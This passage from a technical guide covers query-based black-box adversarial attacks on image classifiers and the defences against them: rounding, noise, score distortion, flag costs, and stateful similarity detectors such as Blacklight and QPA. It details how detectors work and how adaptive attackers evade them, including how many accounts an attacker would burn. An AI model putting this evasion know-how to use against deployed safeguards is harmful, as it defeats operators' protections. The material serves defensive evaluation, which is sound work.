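The operator can measure how much rounding protects a particular model by running Square Attack with the scores rounded to three, two and one decimals and comparing the success rates at each query budget.

### Adding noise

An operator can add random noise to the image before the model processes it, or to the scores afterwards. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) analyses the first option. For every query, the defender adds new Gaussian noise of size ν to each colour value. The attacker compares the scores of two images that differ by a small random change of size μ, but the defender's noise causes part of the difference between those scores.

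What matters is the ratio of the two sizes. In the researchers' analysis, an upper bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to

(ν/μ + 0.71)².

Noise as large as the attacker's change raises the bound to 5.8 times its value without noise, and noise twice as large raises it to about 15 times. But the bound does not predict how an attack will perform, and the NES attack still failed on almost no images when ν and μ were both 0.01.

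An attacker can respond by making larger changes, but Qin and colleagues found that this made attacks fail more often or need more queries. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%, and that of the bandit attack from 5.0% to 25.7%. Square Attack needed twice as many queries on average when its step setting rose from 0.3 to 0.5. A large ν therefore helps the defender, but it also makes the model misclassify more ordinary images. In the running example, noise with ν = 0.01 has an ℓ2 length of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. Many adversarial changes are no longer than this, but the noise does much less harm because it points in a random direction. The researchers also trained the model further on noisy images to make it tolerate more noise.

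Adding noise to the scores after the prediction does not change the label, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out, but it makes the scores less accurate for customers.

Against either kind of noise, an attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. Suppose the noise in each score has a typical size of σ and the attacker wants to detect a true difference of s between two images. After M queries for each image, the noise in the difference has a typical size of σ√(2/M). This is as small as s when

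M = 2(σ/s)²,

and the attacker then gets the sign of the difference right about 84% of the time. With σ = 0.01, a difference of 0.0003 takes about 2,200 queries per image. A difference of 0.05 takes only one. Noise that makes it hopeless to measure tiny slopes may hardly affect an attack that changes whole squares.

This helps to explain why researchers disagree about averaging. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) calls it impractical because each gradient estimate took a huge number of repeated queries. Qin and colleagues also conclude that averaging has a limited effect. But *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging 5 or 10 answers could weaken randomised defences on CIFAR-10 even when the total number of queries stayed the same. An attacker who has 1,000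 queries and averages ten answers per image can try only 100 different images, so the less noisy answers made up for trying a tenth as many images. An operator should therefore repeat each test with averaging, using the same total number of queries, and rely on whichever result favours the attacker.

### Scores that mislead on purpose

Some newer defences distort the scores more deliberately. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the model's raw scores by a new random number for every query, before the model converts them into probabilities. This never changes the order of the scores, so the label stays the same. For example, if "tabby cat" has an 80% probability and there is only one other class, halving the raw scores gives 67% and doubling them gives 94%. An attacker who sees the probability fall from 94% to 67% can't tell whether the last change to the image helped.

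The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with four classifiers and six attacks. The defence improved robustness against Square Attack by up to 80% and distorted the scores less than the other random defences tested. Still, a customer who sends uncertain cases to a reviewer would notice if the same photograph scored 67% on one query and 94% on another.

A defence can also distort scores according to a fixed rule instead of at random. An earlier defence, AAA, does this to mislead attackers who follow the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues built an attack that takes the rule into account, and its success rate was more than 35% higher than that of attacks that don't. The defence in the gradient confusion paper, from October 2026, also chooses misleading probabilities. The paper reports much lower attack success at unchanged accuracy, including against attackers who know about the defence.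 Until other groups have attacked this defence, AAA's weakness against an attack designed for it is a reason to treat these results with caution.

Defences that change only the scores can't raise the number of queries an attacker needs above what the best label-only attack needs, because the attacker can ignore the scores and run that attack instead. If it needs 328 queries on the operator's model, even a perfect distortion of the scores raises the number only to 328. Noise in the image or inside the model can raise it further, because it also makes the label unreliable near the decision boundary, but it reduces accuracy.

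### When some queries cost more than others

Counting every query alike is reasonable for an API that sells labels for photographs. But on a social network that filters uploads, an ordinary holiday picture costs the uploader almost nothing, while a picture that the filter recognises as prohibited can lead to a suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the attacker's cost as

cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged,

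where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

At least half of the queries in the label-only attacks the researchers measured were flagged, and 84% were flagged in Boundary Attack. The researchers then redesigned some of the attacks, which reduced the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 but required more unflagged queries. The table applies these results to a service that allows 1,000 queries a day per account and blocks an account after seven flags. The total counts for the redesigned attacks can be calculated from the reported reductions and increases.

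| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts lost to flags | Accounts needed to finish in one day under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 35 | 1 |
| RayS, redesigned | about 390 | 103 | 15 | 1 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 137 | 2 |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | about 1.1 million | about 610 | 88 | about 1,130 |
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 711 | 10 |
| OPT, redesigned | about 1.7 million | 686 | 98 | about 1,670 |

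For the original attacks, the flags matter far more than the query limit. One account could send all 328 RayS queries in a day, but the flags would use up 35 accounts. For the redesigned versions of HopSkipJump and OPT, the query limit is the greater obstacle. An attacker who avoids one rule is therefore constrained by the other. RayS is the exception, because its redesigned version cuts the flags by more than half and needs only about a fifth more queries in total.

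Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the RayS comparison on the commercial detector, using 200 images. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The redesigned one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The detector's maker doesn't punish anyone for sending images that get flagged, since it sells the detector for checking such images, so the researchers applied Facebook's rules. Facebook stops an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. At seven flags per account, the original attack would take 25 accounts and the redesigned one 12. Eykholt and colleagues object that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, which is true if someone adds up the flags across accounts.

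An attack designed only to avoid flagged queries can use too many unflagged ones. Salmani and colleagues give the example of X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, they assume, suspends an account after about ten violations. They estimate that the redesigned HopSkipJump sends a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flags would get 10 accounts suspended, while sending the unflagged queries in one day would take about 400 accounts. Their ratio looks too high, since the counts in the table give about 190,000 unflagged queries per 100 flags, but the unflagged queries still require more accounts with those counts. The attacker would lose about 61 accounts to flags and need about 470 to send everything in one day. An attacker willing to wait could instead spread the queries over eight days using 61 accounts.

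Salmani and colleagues adapted four label-only attacks to minimise the weighted total of flagged and unflagged queries, for any ratio between the two weights. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance on one ImageNet classifier, where a lower number means a better attack. An unflagged query counts as 1 unit. The total is limited to 10,000 units when a flagged query counts as 2, and to 250,000 units when it counts as 1,000.

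| Attack | Flag costs 2: original | Flag costs 2: adapted | Flag costs 1,000: original | Flag costs 1,000: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 4.09 | 3.45 | 17.49 | 7.59 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 | 2.13 | 23.72 | 12.28 |
| GeoDA | 2.80 | 2.93 | 10.80 | 5.78 |
| CGBA | 1.21 | 1.15 | 9.97 | 6.23 |

Adapting the attack makes little difference when each flag uses little of the attacker's budget, but it cuts the distance by 38% to 57% when each flag uses 1,000 units. The choice of attack matters as much, since the original CGBA did better than the adapted HopSkipJump. The larger budget allows at most 250 flags, or about 36 accounts at seven flags each, which was enough to reduce the median distance to about 6. An operator who tests a filter should therefore record total and flagged queries separately, and include a recent attack that accounts for how much of the budget flagged and unflagged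 queries each use.

Blocking accounts that collect too many flags also hinders attacks that a query limit can't stop. Suppose the operator blocks an account at its seventh flag. A score-based attack usually starts from the prohibited picture, so nearly every query before the first success is flagged. At 63 queries per success, that is about 62 flags, which would use up nine accounts. A transfer attack raises a flag each time an image fails to fool the filter. If 20% of the attacker's images get through, an account will have posted 1.75 of them on average before the operator blocks it. If 79% get through, as in the best transfer to ResNet-50 that Song and colleagues measured, it will have posted about 26.

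## Auditing the query history for near-duplicate inputs

A query-based attack works on one picture at a time, changing it slightly between queries to measure a slope or try a small step. The log of an attack on the cat photograph would contain hundreds or thousands of nearly identical cats, whereas ordinary customers mostly send unrelated pictures. Similarity detection, which researchers usually call stateful detection, looks for this pattern.

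To measure how strong the pattern is, Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier in *Blacklight* and compared each query with the one before it. The average ℓ2 distance was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two ordinary images picked at random. An audit has a harder task because it compares each new image with every stored one. If the store holds a million images, the closest one may look very similar to the new image even though a random one doesn't.

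### The four parts of an audit

Every detector of this kind has four parts. A feature extractor turns each query into a short description, because comparing the images themselves would take too long. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes on a six-core server to compare one 224 × 224 image with a million earlier ones. A query store keeps the descriptions for a limited time, either separately for each account or for all accounts together. A distance threshold determines how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match, and the fourth part is the action the detector takes after a match.

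In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built what they believe was the first detector that uses the query history to catch attackers making adversarial examples. A year later, Blacklight changed all four parts of that detector.

| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | A neural network that turns an image into 256 numbers | 50 hashes of short runs of rounded colour values |
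| Query store | One per account | One for all accounts |
| Threshold for a match | Small average distance to the 50 nearest stored queries | More than 25 hashes in common with any one stored query |
| Action | Ban the account and clear its history | Reject the query |

### Measuring the distance to the nearest queries

Distance between pixels is a poor measure of how alike two pictures look. If a customer shifts a photograph sideways by one pixel, almost every colour value changes, although a person would see no difference. Chen and colleagues therefore trained an encoder, a small neural network that gives similar descriptions to pictures that look alike. They trained it on two kinds of pairs. One kind consisted of a picture and a slightly altered copy, with descriptions e₁ and e₂. The other consisted of two different pictures, with descriptions e₃ and e₄. Training minimised

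‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²).

The first term pulls the copies together, and the second pushes different pictures apart until the distance between them is at least m = √10.

For each new query, the detector finds the k nearest descriptions in the account's history and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if someone sent the whole set in random order. They chose k = 50 as a compromise. A larger k allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, but the benefit levels off at about 50, and the detector can't flag anything until it has stored k queries.

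*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with k = 3 and ten queries, a to j. The detector stores a, b and c without checking them. When d arrives, it measures the distance from d to each. Suppose the distances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the threshold is 1. The average distance, 0.5, is below the threshold, so the detector flags d and clears the history. It then has to store e, f and g before it can check h. Ten queries can therefore produce at most two detections. With k = 50, there can be at most one detection for every 51 queries.

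Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two targeted label-only attacks. NES took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, while Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. That is about one detection every 51 queries for each attack, which is close to the detector's maximum rate. Both attacks still succeeded on every image, because the test let the attacker continue from a new account after each ban. The attacker would therefore need about 6,377 accounts for NES or 288 for Boundary Attack.

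Storing the query history costs little. Google's image API allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute at the time, or 10.8 million in 100 hours. Storing 256 numbers for each query takes 5.5 GB, which cost about $0.14 a month. The time needed to check each query is a bigger problem if the operator puts all accounts in one store, because the detector compares each new query with every stored one. Li and colleagues found that this took 12 seconds per query with a million small images in the store, while the classifier needed 0.05 seconds.

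### How Blacklight matches fingerprints

Blacklight avoids this search by turning each picture into a fingerprint that it can look up in an index. It makes the fingerprint in four steps:

1. It adds a secret random number to each colour value, wraps the result around at 255, divides by 50 and rounds down. Most small changes disappear in the rounding. The secret numbers keep outsiders from knowing where one rounded value ends and the next begins.
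2. It writes the rounded values in one long row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows per image.
3. It puts each window through a secure hash function, which turns the window into a number that looks random. The same window always gives the same hash, but changing one rounded value gives a completely different one.
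4. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the fingerprint. Since the hashes look random, this amounts to a random sample of the windows, but one that comes out the same every time for the same picture.

Here is a miniature version with eight colour values, windows of three, fingerprints of three hashes and no secret numbers. The hashes are made up.

| | Original picture | Attacker's next query | Unrelated picture |
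|---|---|---|---|
| Colour values | 12, 68, 121, 133, 187, 226, 94, 30 | 15, 61, 128, 127, 194, 219, 102, 25 | 210, 205, 160, 70, 20, 115, 140, 170 |
| Rounded values | 0 1 2 2 3 4 1 0 | 0 1 2 2 3 4 2 0 | 4 4 3 1 0 2 2 3 |
| Windows | 012, 122, 223, 234, 341, 410 | 012, 122, 223, 234, 342, 420 | 443, 431, 310, 102, 022, 223 |
| Hashes | 47, 91, 15, 78, 63, 22 | 47, 91, 15, 78, 35, 84 | 56, 19, 88, 70, 33, 15 |
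| Fingerprint | 91, 78, 63 | 91, 84, 78 | 88, 70, 56 |

The attacker changed all eight values, but only one change, from 94 to 102, was enough to reach the next rounded value. Two of the three hashes in the fingerprint still match the original, so a detector that requires more than half to match flags the query. The unrelated picture shares one window with the original by chance, but that window's hash is too small to be in either fingerprint.

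To find matches quickly, Blacklight keeps an index of which stored queries contain each hash. It looks up the new picture's 50 hashes and finds the stored query that shares the most of them. The lookup takes about the same time however many queries are stored.

How much can a picture change before Blacklight stops recognising it? In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) derive an upper bound on the chance of a match. If D of a picture's N windows have changed, the chance is at most

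the sum over j = 26, …, 50 of C(N − D, j) × C(D, 50 − j) / C(N, 50),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the chance that more than 25 of 50 randomly drawn windows are among the unchanged ones. With 3,053 windows, it is about 99.8% if 30% of the windows have changed, 44% if half have changed and 0.1% if 70% have changed. The researchers found that actual match rates on CIFAR-10 were close to the bound.

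The formula explains why attacks that estimate gradients are easy to detect. A typical probe moves each colour value by 0.001, or about a quarter of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Only about 0.5% of the values change after rounding. Even a window of 50 values, the length that Blacklight uses for ImageNet, has a 77% chance of staying the same, so two such pictures are practically certain to match.

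### What Blacklight detected

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four classifiers, one each for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran 1,000 targeted attacks of each type on each classifier (500 on ImageNet), with up to 100,000 queries per attack. The table shows the ImageNet results. The last two columns are for the same attacks without Blacklight.

| Attack | First flag, average query | Share of queries flagged | Success without Blacklight | Mean queries without Blacklight |
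|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 2 | 99.4% | 99% | 11,201 |
| ECO, with scores | 2 | 99.6% | 93% | 11,304 |
| NES, label-only | 2 | 98.2% | 20% | 63,492 |
| QEBA | 6 | 98.3% | 100% | 10,293 |
| HopSkipJump | 7 | 98.7% | 99% | 12,402 |
| SurFree | 7 | 97.6% | 100% | 8,783 |
| Policy-Driven | 8 | 99.1% | 100% | 10,368 |
| Boundary Attack | 42 | 95.1% | 74% | 67,356 |

Blacklight detected every attack on all four classifiers. When it also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, even though the attackers continued after each rejection.

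Boundary Attack is the hardest to detect because it starts from a different picture and moves slowly toward the original. On the three classifiers with smaller inputs, Blacklight flagged only about 64% of the attack's queries. The attack still failed every time, even with a million queries. If the missed queries were as useful to the attacker as the others, the attack would only have taken about three times as long. The missed queries probably come mostly from the early part of the attack, when the steps are large, while Blacklight blocks the small steps that the attacker needs at the end.

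These results are limited because the attackers didn't adapt to the detector and the eight attacks tested don't include the bandit attack, Square Attack or P-RGF. Most of the eight take thousands of queries, which makes them easier to detect than the short attacks that worry operators most.

Blacklight can also protect models that classify text. Li and colleagues replaced each word in a film review with a list of numbers and then made the fingerprint as before. Blacklight detected three text attacks on the second query, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

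### False positives, storage and delay

Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the test images for the four classifiers. It was higher on larger collections and on images that resemble each other.

| Legitimate pictures | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| One million random ImageNet pictures | 0.37% |
| Flickr pictures, 80,000 for each of 20 search terms | 0.37% on average, from 0.03% ("fly") to 1.01% ("snail") |
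| About 554,000 frames from videos of celebrities | 1.74% |

On an API with a million legitimate queries a day, a rate of 0.37% would mean 3,700 wrongly rejected queries. The researchers removed exact duplicates before the last two tests, although customers do send the same file twice. Identical pictures have identical fingerprints, so including the 33,227 duplicate video frames would raise the rate of wrong rejections in the video test from 1.74% to about 7.3%.

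Operators can avoid most of this problem by returning the stored answer when a query exactly duplicates an earlier one. An attacker then learns nothing new from the duplicate and can't average away random noise in the scores by sending the same image repeatedly.

The settings also affect the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised the rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 0.74%. Li and colleagues lengthened the windows for handwritten digits from 20 values to 50, because those pictures have large black backgrounds that produce many identical windows. An operator whose customers send scanned documents or photos of products on a white background may also need longer windows.

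A fingerprint takes 1.6 KB, so a million fit in about 2 GB. Li and colleagues cite a figure of 300 million pictures a day for Facebook, which would produce 480 GB of fingerprints daily. They assume the operator clears the store every day or two. With a million fingerprints stored, checking a small image took 4 to 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Larger images take longer because they have more windows to hash. On a graphics processor, the check took 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet.

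PIHA, a detector published in 2023, uses perceptual hashing. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a slightly brighter or more compressed copy gets nearly the same hash. PIHA flags a query if its hash differs only slightly from a stored one. This tolerance helps to detect attackers but can also flag innocent customers. Li and colleagues tested dhash, a simple perceptual hash, and found that it flagged more than 10% of the Flickr pictures and 67% of the video frames. PIHA uses a different hash, so these rates don't apply to it directly, but an operator should test it on the most similar pictures its customers send before relying on it.

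### One store or many, and what to do about a match

Li and colleagues ran their eight attacks against the detector by Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, moving to a new account after every ban. The detector first fired after 52 to 54 queries and flagged only about 1% to 2% of all queries. The attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, as often as they did without a detector. PRADA, another per-account detector, looks for unusual patterns in the distances between an account's queries. It took 111 to 115 queries to fire and didn't stop the attacks either.

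A store shared across accounts detects the next version of a picture whichever account sends it. But it can also match pictures from innocent customers, for example when two newspapers upload the same agency photograph. This risk grows with the number of pictures in the store. A per-account store compares each customer's pictures only with that customer's earlier ones.

Whether an operator should ban the account or only reject the query depends on the false positive rate. Even at 0.1% per query, an operator who bans accounts after a single match would lose most of its regular customers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. If the operator only rejects the query, a customer flagged by mistake loses one answer. But rejection works only if the detector flags nearly every query in an attack, because each query it misses gives the attacker information.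 If the detector can flag only one in every 51 queries, the operator has to ban accounts for it to have much effect.

Li and colleagues also considered sending attackers misleading answers. They decided against it because making them up takes more computation, and the operator would have to make sure none was accidentally useful.

An operator can reject every matching query and also suspend any account that has many matches. Suppose the limit is 20 matches in 1,000 queries. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary customer would have about one match. An attacker would reach the limit within about 30 queries if Blacklight flagged the same share of them as in most of its tests. But a customer who uploads video frames would have about 17 matches at the measured rate of 1.74%, and could easily exceed the limit by chance. That customer needs a higher limit or an exemption that the operator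 reviews by hand.

### Can priors get an attack past the audit?

A prior reduces the number of queries an attack needs, but it doesn't necessarily make those queries less alike. The next table compares the attack lengths from earlier sections with the two detectors. The third column assumes one ban per 51 queries. The last column assumes that a shared detector fires on the eighth query, Blacklight's slowest average in the tests above, excluding Boundary Attack.

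| Attack | Queries | Accounts lost, one store per account | Share of attack done by the eighth query |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES on Inception v3 | 1,735 | 34 | 0.5% |
| Bandit attack with both priors, same images | 703 | 13 | 1.1% |
| Attack without a prior on ResNet-50 | 673 | 13 | 1.2% |
| P-RGF on ResNet-50 | 265 | 5 | 3% |
| Square Attack on CIFAR-10 | 63 | 1 | 13% |
| MCGAttack on ResNet-50, successes only | 4 | 0 | finished |
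| Transfer attack | 1 | 0 | finished |

Prior knowledge helps an attacker much more against per-account bans than against a shared query store that rejects near-duplicates. Under bans, an attack that needs fewer queries loses proportionally fewer accounts, and Square Attack loses only one. With the shared store, an attack cut from 673 queries to 265 still has 97% of its queries left to make when the detector first fires.

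Li and colleagues tested two attacks on CIFAR-10 that start from an adversarial example made on a surrogate model. These attacks needed 1,473 and 1,240 queries on average, compared with 12,621 for NES without a surrogate. Blacklight still detected every attack attempt on the second query and flagged about 99% of the attacks' queries.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on a per-account detector. They used adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes someone else's classifier do a different job by putting a specially designed frame around every input. The researchers made classifiers trained on everyday objects grade eye disease and recognise skin lesions. The attacker can design the frame entirely through queries to the target, or design it on a surrogate first and then adjust it with queries to the target.

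| Task and target | Surrogate | Accuracy on the new task | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, AlexNet | none | 79.3% | 134,400 | 2,266 |
| Eye disease, AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 26,400 | 452 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | none | 79.1% | 51,480 | 973 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | AlexNet | 80.4% | 8,580 | 144 |

The surrogates cut queries by 80% and 83%, and detections fell almost in proportion, by 80% and 85%. The attacker would still lose at least 144 accounts in the cases shown. This deters someone who wants free computing time, but perhaps not someone with more at stake.

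Li and colleagues tested how short an attack must be to escape detection by Blacklight. They took queries at regular intervals from their recorded CIFAR-10 attacks and ran Blacklight on only those queries. The table gives the share of attacks it detected.

| Attack | 500 queries | 100 queries | 50 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ECO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
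| HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 90% | 89% | 48% |
| NES, label-only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31% |

They also simulated an attacker who learns the exact gradient from every query. With projected gradient descent, this attacker needed only 3.1 queries on average, and Blacklight still detected 81% of the attacks. A real attack that finishes in ten queries might take larger steps than one simulated by thinning out a recording of a long attack. Still, the results suggest that Blacklight remains useful well below 50 queries, where the detector by Chen and colleagues can't flag an attack.

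Neither detector can catch a transfer attack that succeeds on its first query. If the first query fails and the attacker submits another version of the same photograph, a shared store can compare the two. But if the attacker submits 20 different photographs once each, the store has no near-duplicates to match.

Both groups therefore suggest combining the audit with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made using several other models. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The success rate of a simple untargeted transfer attack fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, and that of a stronger one fell from 59.1% to 16.4%. The model's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%, so most of the remaining successful attacks may have used pictures the model would have misclassified anyway.

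## Testing an audit against attackers who adapt

Blacklight stopped every attack in the main tests by Li and colleagues, but those attackers didn't adjust to the detector. The researchers also tried several countermeasures aimed at Blacklight and reported that it withstood them. But a real attacker may find a change that a detector's developers didn't try, so an operator needs to know how an audit performs against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and changes the attack in response.

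Defences have so far done poorly against attackers who adapt. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports adaptive attacks that raised success against similarity detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%. A detector that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against another. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues' detector withstood the adaptive attack they tested it against, but that later work defeated it. Defences that distort the scores are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* reports that such attacks bypass even the best earlier defence that operators can add without changing the model.

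### What a detection rate leaves out

Researchers choose an attack's settings to suit the models and defences that exist at the time. The attack may then fail against a new detector only because the settings are wrong for it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore regard tests with unmodified attacks as necessary but of very limited use. They also point out that random testing is unlikely to find rare failures, whereas an attacker looks for them on purpose. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

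A test should assume that the attacker knows how the detector works. The operator may keep a few values secret, such as the random numbers Blacklight adds to each picture, but Carlini and colleagues require that such secrets be easy to replace and impossible to work out by sending queries. Blacklight's numbers only partly meet the first requirement, because changing them makes the stored fingerprints useless for comparison. The operator would then have to clear the store or recompute the fingerprints from saved pictures.

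A fair test must also respect the limits set by a defence's developers. GWAD, a detector from 2025, looks for attack-like patterns in the changes from one query to the next. Its developers count an attack as successful only if it changes the picture by at most 10% of the picture's ℓ2 length. Ali and colleagues ran the ordinary Square Attack against GWAD on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 images. With ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of them, but it stayed within the developers' limit while succeeding on only 14.9%. With ε = 0.01, it succeeded on 63.8%, and almost all of those successes met the limit, so only this second result clearly contradicts the developers' claims.

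Even for unmodified attacks, detection rates vary with the set-up. In Blacklight's original ImageNet tests, the detector flagged 97.6% of the queries in SurFree attacks. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Blacklight flagged only 5% of SurFree's queries, also on ImageNet. The original attacks took 8,783 queries on average without a defence, while the later ones were untargeted and took 645. Blacklight stopped all the attacks in both tests, so the share of flagged queries was a poor guide to whether an attack would succeed.

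### The trade-off between detection and false positives

A similarity detector flags a query if its features are within a distance τ of an earlier query's. Raising τ flags more attack queries but also more ordinary ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to prove how good this trade-off can get.

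The analysis starts with a simplified detector that rounds each of a picture's d values to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. Ordinary pictures are scattered around widely spaced whole-number points, so they rarely match. The attacker adds bell-curve noise of size β to every value, as in NES.

An attack query matches the original picture if no value crosses into the next whole number. For a picture exactly on one of the points, which is the best case for the detector, a single value stays put with probability 2Φ(0.5/β) − 1, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If F is the false positive rate, it follows that

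detection rate ≤ F + (1 − F) × [2Φ(0.5/β) − 1]ᵈ.

The formula printed in the paper is much weaker. It uses the chance that the noise moves every value across a boundary, although moving one is enough to prevent a match. For an image with thousands of values, that chance is practically zero, so the formula allows a detection rate of almost 100% whatever the noise.

For d = 3,072 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the corrected formula caps the detection rate at 99.8% for β = 0.1, 82% for β = 0.125 and 7% for β = 0.15. Allowing a false positive rate of 1% would raise the cap for β = 0.15 only to 8%. Real detectors fail less abruptly because they accept partial matches.

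The second result covers detectors with an adjustable threshold. It assumes that features preserve distances roughly. If two pictures are a distance r apart, their features must be at least K_L × r and at most K_U × r apart. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The detector can flag a picture with added noise only if the noise is no longer than τ/K_L.
2. It always flags two ordinary pictures that are within τ/K_U of each other. If M is the average distance between ordinary pictures, at most a share M × K_U/τ of pairs can be farther apart than that (by Markov's inequality).
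3. The share of ordinary pairs that the detector doesn't flag, 1 − F, can't be larger than this. So τ is at most K_U × M/(1 − F).

Combining the first and third steps gives

detection rate ≤ probability that the noise is no longer than (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − F).

This limit is too loose to help an operator choose a threshold. K_U is at least as large as K_L, so the limit stays near 100% until the noise is about as long as the average distance between two unrelated pictures. Raising F from 0.1% to 1% changes the length in the formula by less than 1%. Blacklight and PIHA don't meet the assumption, because two different pictures can have identical features, which makes K_L zero.

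Here, F is the chance that two particular ordinary pictures match, but a detector with a million stored pictures compares each query with all of them. To keep the false positive rate per query at 0.1%, F would have to be about one in a billion if the comparisons were independent.

Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA. They measured false positives on up to a million pictures and detection on 100 pictures with added noise. At every noise level, detecting more attack queries meant more false positives. Larger noise made the trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both detectors did poorly once the noise level β exceeded 0.01.

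But larger noise also hurts the attacker. When the researchers followed gradients estimated with more noise, the loss rose less. This experiment is better evidence than the theorem they offer to explain it, which can't be right as stated. For very small β, the theorem implies that the estimate almost certainly has about the same length as the true gradient, but by the paper's own definition the estimate shrinks towards zero.

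An operator's threshold therefore only has to catch enough attack queries to keep the remaining attacks from making useful progress. The operator can choose the highest false positive rate that customers will tolerate and find the matching threshold on real traffic. They can then run attacks with several sizes of noise at that threshold and record how often the attacks succeed and how often the audit detects them.

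Sometimes no threshold works. AdvQDet, another recent detector, uses a neural network to describe each picture and flags a query if its description is too similar to that of an earlier query. Its developers had not reported a false positive rate, so Ali and colleagues measured one on German traffic signs, counting a false positive when a sign matched a different kind of sign.

| Sign | False positives, similarity threshold 0.90 | False positives, similarity threshold 0.95 |
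|---|---|---|
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |

When AdvQDet finds a match, it returns the stored answer for the earlier picture. A customer who sends a picture of an 80 speed-limit sign could therefore get the answer for a different sign. The stricter matching threshold may be acceptable for stop signs, but neither threshold would suit an API that reads speed limits.

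### Judging a group of queries together

Blacklight compares a new query with one earlier query at a time, whereas query provenance analysis (QPA), the detector by Li, Zhang and colleagues, examines relationships among many queries. QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. The researchers set the minimum similarity by comparing 1,000 ordinary queries and choosing the level that only the most similar tenth exceeded. Over time, the links join related queries into groups.

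QPA scores each group by summing the similarities along its links. Suppose an attack sends 60 queries, and each after the first shares 40% of its hashes with its closest predecessor. Blacklight requires more than half to match, so it flags none of them. In QPA, the 59 links give a score of 59 × 0.4 = 23.6. A customer who uploads the same photograph twice creates one link, with a score of 1. QPA uses the sum because an average would rank the customer's group as more suspicious than the attack.

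QPA then applies Grubbs's test, a statistical test for outliers, to the group with the highest score:

(highest score − mean score) / standard deviation.

If 19 groups have a score of 1 and the attack's group has 23.6, the mean is 2.13 and the standard deviation is 5.05. The attack's group is then 4.25 standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds the critical value of 2.88 for 20 groups at the 1% significance level the researchers chose, so the group counts as suspicious. QPA removes it and repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

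Finally, a small neural network examines the shape of each suspicious group. Many attacks send a cluster of probes around one version of a picture, move to a slightly better version and probe again, producing a chain of clusters. Ordinary queries form less regular groups. In a test with HopSkipJump, removing the network raised the average false positive rate from about zero to 5.29%.

The researchers ran six unmodified attacks on four datasets, mixing them with ordinary queries so that attacks made up 1% of the traffic. QPA flagged 96% of the attack queries on average, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA, and wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary queries. On CIFAR-10, however, it flagged only 76% of the queries in QEBA attacks, while Blacklight flagged 95%. It also took 20 queries to raise its first flag, compared with about five for the other two.

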